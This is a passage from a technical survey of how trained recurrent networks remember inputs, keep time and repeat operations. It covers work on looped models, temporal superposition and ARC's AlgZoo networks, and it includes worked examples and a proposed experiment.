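Simple recurrent networks still have difficulty keeping old inputs unchanged for a long time. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), an ordinary network failed to reproduce symbols after a delay of 100 or 250 steps. A network with a fixed, untrained rule that shifts the contents of its hidden state by one place at every step succeeded at both delays. This network doesn't have to learn how to store the symbols, but its hidden state has a separate section for every step of the sequence. It therefore doesn't reuse units for storage, and the number of units grows with the sequence length.

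### More steps for harder problems

A recurrent network that updates once per symbol performs more updates on a longer input. Other recurrent networks receive the whole problem at once, and the experimenter decides how many updates they perform. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such networks could solve harder problems by performing more updates than they had in training.

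One task was prefix sums, in which the network gives the parity of all the bits up to and including each position. For 1011, the answer is 1101. Each update moves information only a short distance along the string, so longer strings require more updates. The networks learned on strings of 32 bits and mazes of 9 × 9 cells. With more updates than they used in training, they solved many somewhat longer strings and larger mazes that they could not solve otherwise.

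In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) found that the networks' answers stopped improving and deteriorated after very many updates, which they called overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. They gave the network the original problem again at every update, so that the problem could not be lost. They also trained it to continue from partly finished runs without any information about how many updates had already taken place. With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved most 512-bit strings, and their answers stayed stable when they ran longer than necessary.

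These networks learn an update that improves an unfinished answer and leaves a finished one unchanged. They do not learn behaviour tied to a particular update number, which the second change was meant to prevent.

Looped language models apply the same idea to text by repeating a block of transformer layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a random number of loops, averaging 32. Its accuracy levelled off after a few loops on easier multiple-choice questions and after more loops on mathematics problems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained models with up to four loops. Accuracy was highest at about four loops and declined with more. Training with varied numbers of loops seems to make extra loops less likely to reduce accuracy,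 but the models in both papers eventually stop improving, whereas the approximation networks of Hutter and colleagues improve without limit.

### Learning from random programs

Each task so far has one rule. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks only to predict the next symbol in the output of a universal Turing machine running random programs, so every sequence could have a different rule. The programs used seven instructions and up to 200 memory cells, ran for at most 1,000 steps, and wrote up to 256 symbols. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences.

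The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, a method from algorithmic information theory that gives more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry it out exactly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its error from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing the program's unnecessary instructions.

All the networks, including simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, did better than this limit. Larger networks made smaller errors, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. However, the limit is loose, because many programs can produce the same output and the ideal predictor benefits from all of them.

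A separate test used random sources of bits for which the best possible predictor is known. The probability of each bit depends on a varying number of previous bits. The largest LSTMs and transformers matched the best possible predictor on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed.

Transformers trained only on the outputs of random programs were also somewhat better than guessing on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues. But predicting a program's output doesn't require running the program, and in general a recurrent network could not run it step by step, because a program can take hundreds of steps to produce one symbol and the network has only one update per symbol. It has to recognise patterns in the output instead. The experiment is good evidence that networks can learn a broad range of such patterns,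 but it does not show that training produces anything like the universal networks of Siegelmann and Sontag.

### Remembering and timing together

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on short memory tasks and compare them with brain recordings. Some of these networks learn to keep time. *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks* (Zhou, Seay and colleagues, 2023) describes networks of 256 ReLU units that received cue A or cue B and, after a delay, another stimulus. The networks had to report whether the two differed. The cue also predicted the length of the delay, for example 1 second after A and 2.2 seconds after B, and the networks had to use a second output to anticipate when the delay would end.

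Zhou and colleagues trained 17 networks on this task and 17 on a version without timing. Without timing, most units held a constant value during the delay, like a register. With timing, the units usually became active one after another, as in a chain clock. Each cue started a different sequence, so the active units indicated both which cue had arrived and how long ago.

These clocks developed gradually. Early in training, the networks could already remember the cue, and the activity of some units changed slowly throughout the delay. As timing improved, this ramping activity turned into sequences. Zhou and colleagues point out that ramps could also have encoded both the cue and the time, so the task alone does not explain why the networks developed sequences instead.

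When the task required the networks to distinguish the two cues, they tracked the delay after each cue with mostly different units. In another task, the correct response depended on the length of the delay and on the second stimulus, but not on which cue had come first. There the networks tracked the delay with largely the same units for both cues. With 256 units available, there was little pressure to reuse the same units when the cues had to be distinguished.

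A chain is one of several possible clocks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms that can produce sequences. In one, the hidden state drifts through a region where it changes very slowly. In the other, it goes round a closed loop, as in a ring clock. The mechanism that emerged in training depended on the length of the delay and on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At each learning rate, the networks stopped learning the task when the delay exceeded a certain length. A hand-built clock can handle any delay if it has enough units.

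Trained networks also have something like registers and gates. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks trained on memory tasks repeatedly converged to a circuit that stores variables and combines them over time. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), a network had to store two items and output them in order after a variable delay. During recall, the shape of its representation changed, which gave the item due next more influence on the output. An additive gate makes the same selection more abruptly, by setting the unwanted item to 0.

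### Several inputs in two units

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained networks with only two hidden units to repeat each input after a fixed delay. For a delay of three steps, a network has to keep the current input and the three before it. A simple chain would need four units to do this, twice as many as these networks have.

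A small example shows how two units can nearly do this. Let the units be u and v, and update them at the same time by

u ← x − v/2  
v ← u/2,

with the output ρ(−8v). If u is the horizontal coordinate of a point and v the vertical one, each update turns the point by 90 degrees and halves its distance from the centre. The table follows a single input of 1, with zeros before and after it.

| Steps since the input | u | v | Output |
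|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 6 | −1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1/128 | 1/16 |

The input appears at the output after three steps, as it should, and causes only a small error after seven. Its direction in the plane indicates how many steps ago it arrived. The output stays at 0 after one step and after five because the ReLU removes negative values.

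The method fails if inputs come too close together. If another 1 arrives two steps after the first, it contributes −4 to the sum inside the output ReLU at the same time as the first contributes 1. The output is then ρ(−3) = 0, and the first input is lost. Two units can therefore replace four only when most inputs are zero.

Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition. In their trained linear networks, each input also spiralled towards the centre, so old inputs gradually faded. When the output had a ReLU and inputs were rare, training placed many of the directions in the half of the plane where the ReLU outputs zero. When inputs were frequent, training instead spread the directions out, which limited interference.

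The more features a network remembers at once, the shorter the delay it can handle. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a network with two units can keep five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with a delay of three or more. A delay of τ steps requires the network to distinguish τ + 1 ages of each feature, so delays of zero to three steps give 5, 6, 6 and 4 combinations of feature and age. The network seems to have room for about the same number of combinations in each case, which it divides between features and ages.

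Here the same units store different inputs at overlapping times, and the recurrent weights act as a clock by rotating the state. But the task only requires the network to delay its inputs, not to switch between operations.

### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks. Some are ReLU networks that receive a list of random numbers, one per step, and are trained to output the position of the second-largest. The table shows the three that ARC has studied most closely.

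| Units | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

The hand-built network for ten numbers scores better than the trained one, but it has 22 units instead of 16, so we can't conclude that training missed a better 16-unit solution. For two and three numbers, people studied the trained networks and then found more accurate solutions.

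Part of the 16-unit network keeps track of the largest number so far. A ReLU can do this because

max(m, x) = x + ρ(m − x),

where m is the previous maximum and x is the new number. For m = 0.7 and x = 0.4, this gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The network repeats the comparison with the same units for each new number. ARC found five units that compute variations of this, including the maximum of all the numbers except one. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not explain them.

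One reader of ARC's post described the activity of four units using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. This description accounted for about 99% of the variation in the units' values, so they seem to combine sizes with elapsed time. Another reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral after a large number arrives, and that the readout converts the angle into a position in the list. As in the two-unit networks, a rotating state appears to record when a number arrived.

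These findings are provisional. Patterns in a network's activity can be real without being the reason for its answers. ARC measures, in bits, how surprising a network's accuracy remains after an explanation based on its weights, and adds the surprise of any results that the explanation itself relies on. It counts the network as fully understood only if this total doesn't exceed the bits of selection that went into finding the weights. A precise prediction is therefore not enough if it comes from checking a huge number of separate cases. ARC believes it has met this standard for the network with 10 weights and probably for the one with 32, but not for the one with 432.

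### Has anyone found a load–run–hold schedule?

No one has shown that any of these trained networks uses its own clock to load an input, apply the same operation several times and then hold the result, though some learn parts of this process. LSTMs learn counters, and the networks of Zhou and colleagues learn clocks and registers. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues repeat an operation and then keep the answer, but without a clock.

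The tape network of Delétang and colleagues comes closest. Its task was to output a string twice. In one example, it received the symbols a, a, b, a, then eight markers that gave it time to compute, then eight markers of a second kind, during which it had to output the result. Within the first seven steps, it wrote the string to the tape, duplicated it and returned to the start. It then waited without moving the tape and began its output when the second kind of marker appeared. The network followed a schedule of loading, running and holding, but the markers signalled when to start the output, and the data were on an external tape instead of in the units.

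A better test would give a network one number at the first step and only zeros afterwards, so the input could not signal the phase. The network might have to apply the tent map three times and then keep the answer for a varying number of steps. If it succeeded, researchers could check whether they can identify the phase from its hidden state, whatever the starting number.

That would not be enough, because a network can contain information about time without using it. Zhou and colleagues could estimate the elapsed time quite well even from networks trained without any timing requirement. Researchers would also have to change the suspected clock during a run without changing the stored number. In the hand-built load–run–hold network, an input of 0.3 normally leads to 0.4. Moving the clock back by one phase during the run makes the network apply the tent map a fourth time, which gives 0.8.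 If a trained network gave the same result, and disabling the same few units disrupted every application of the map, that would be strong evidence that the network reuses those units under a clock's control.
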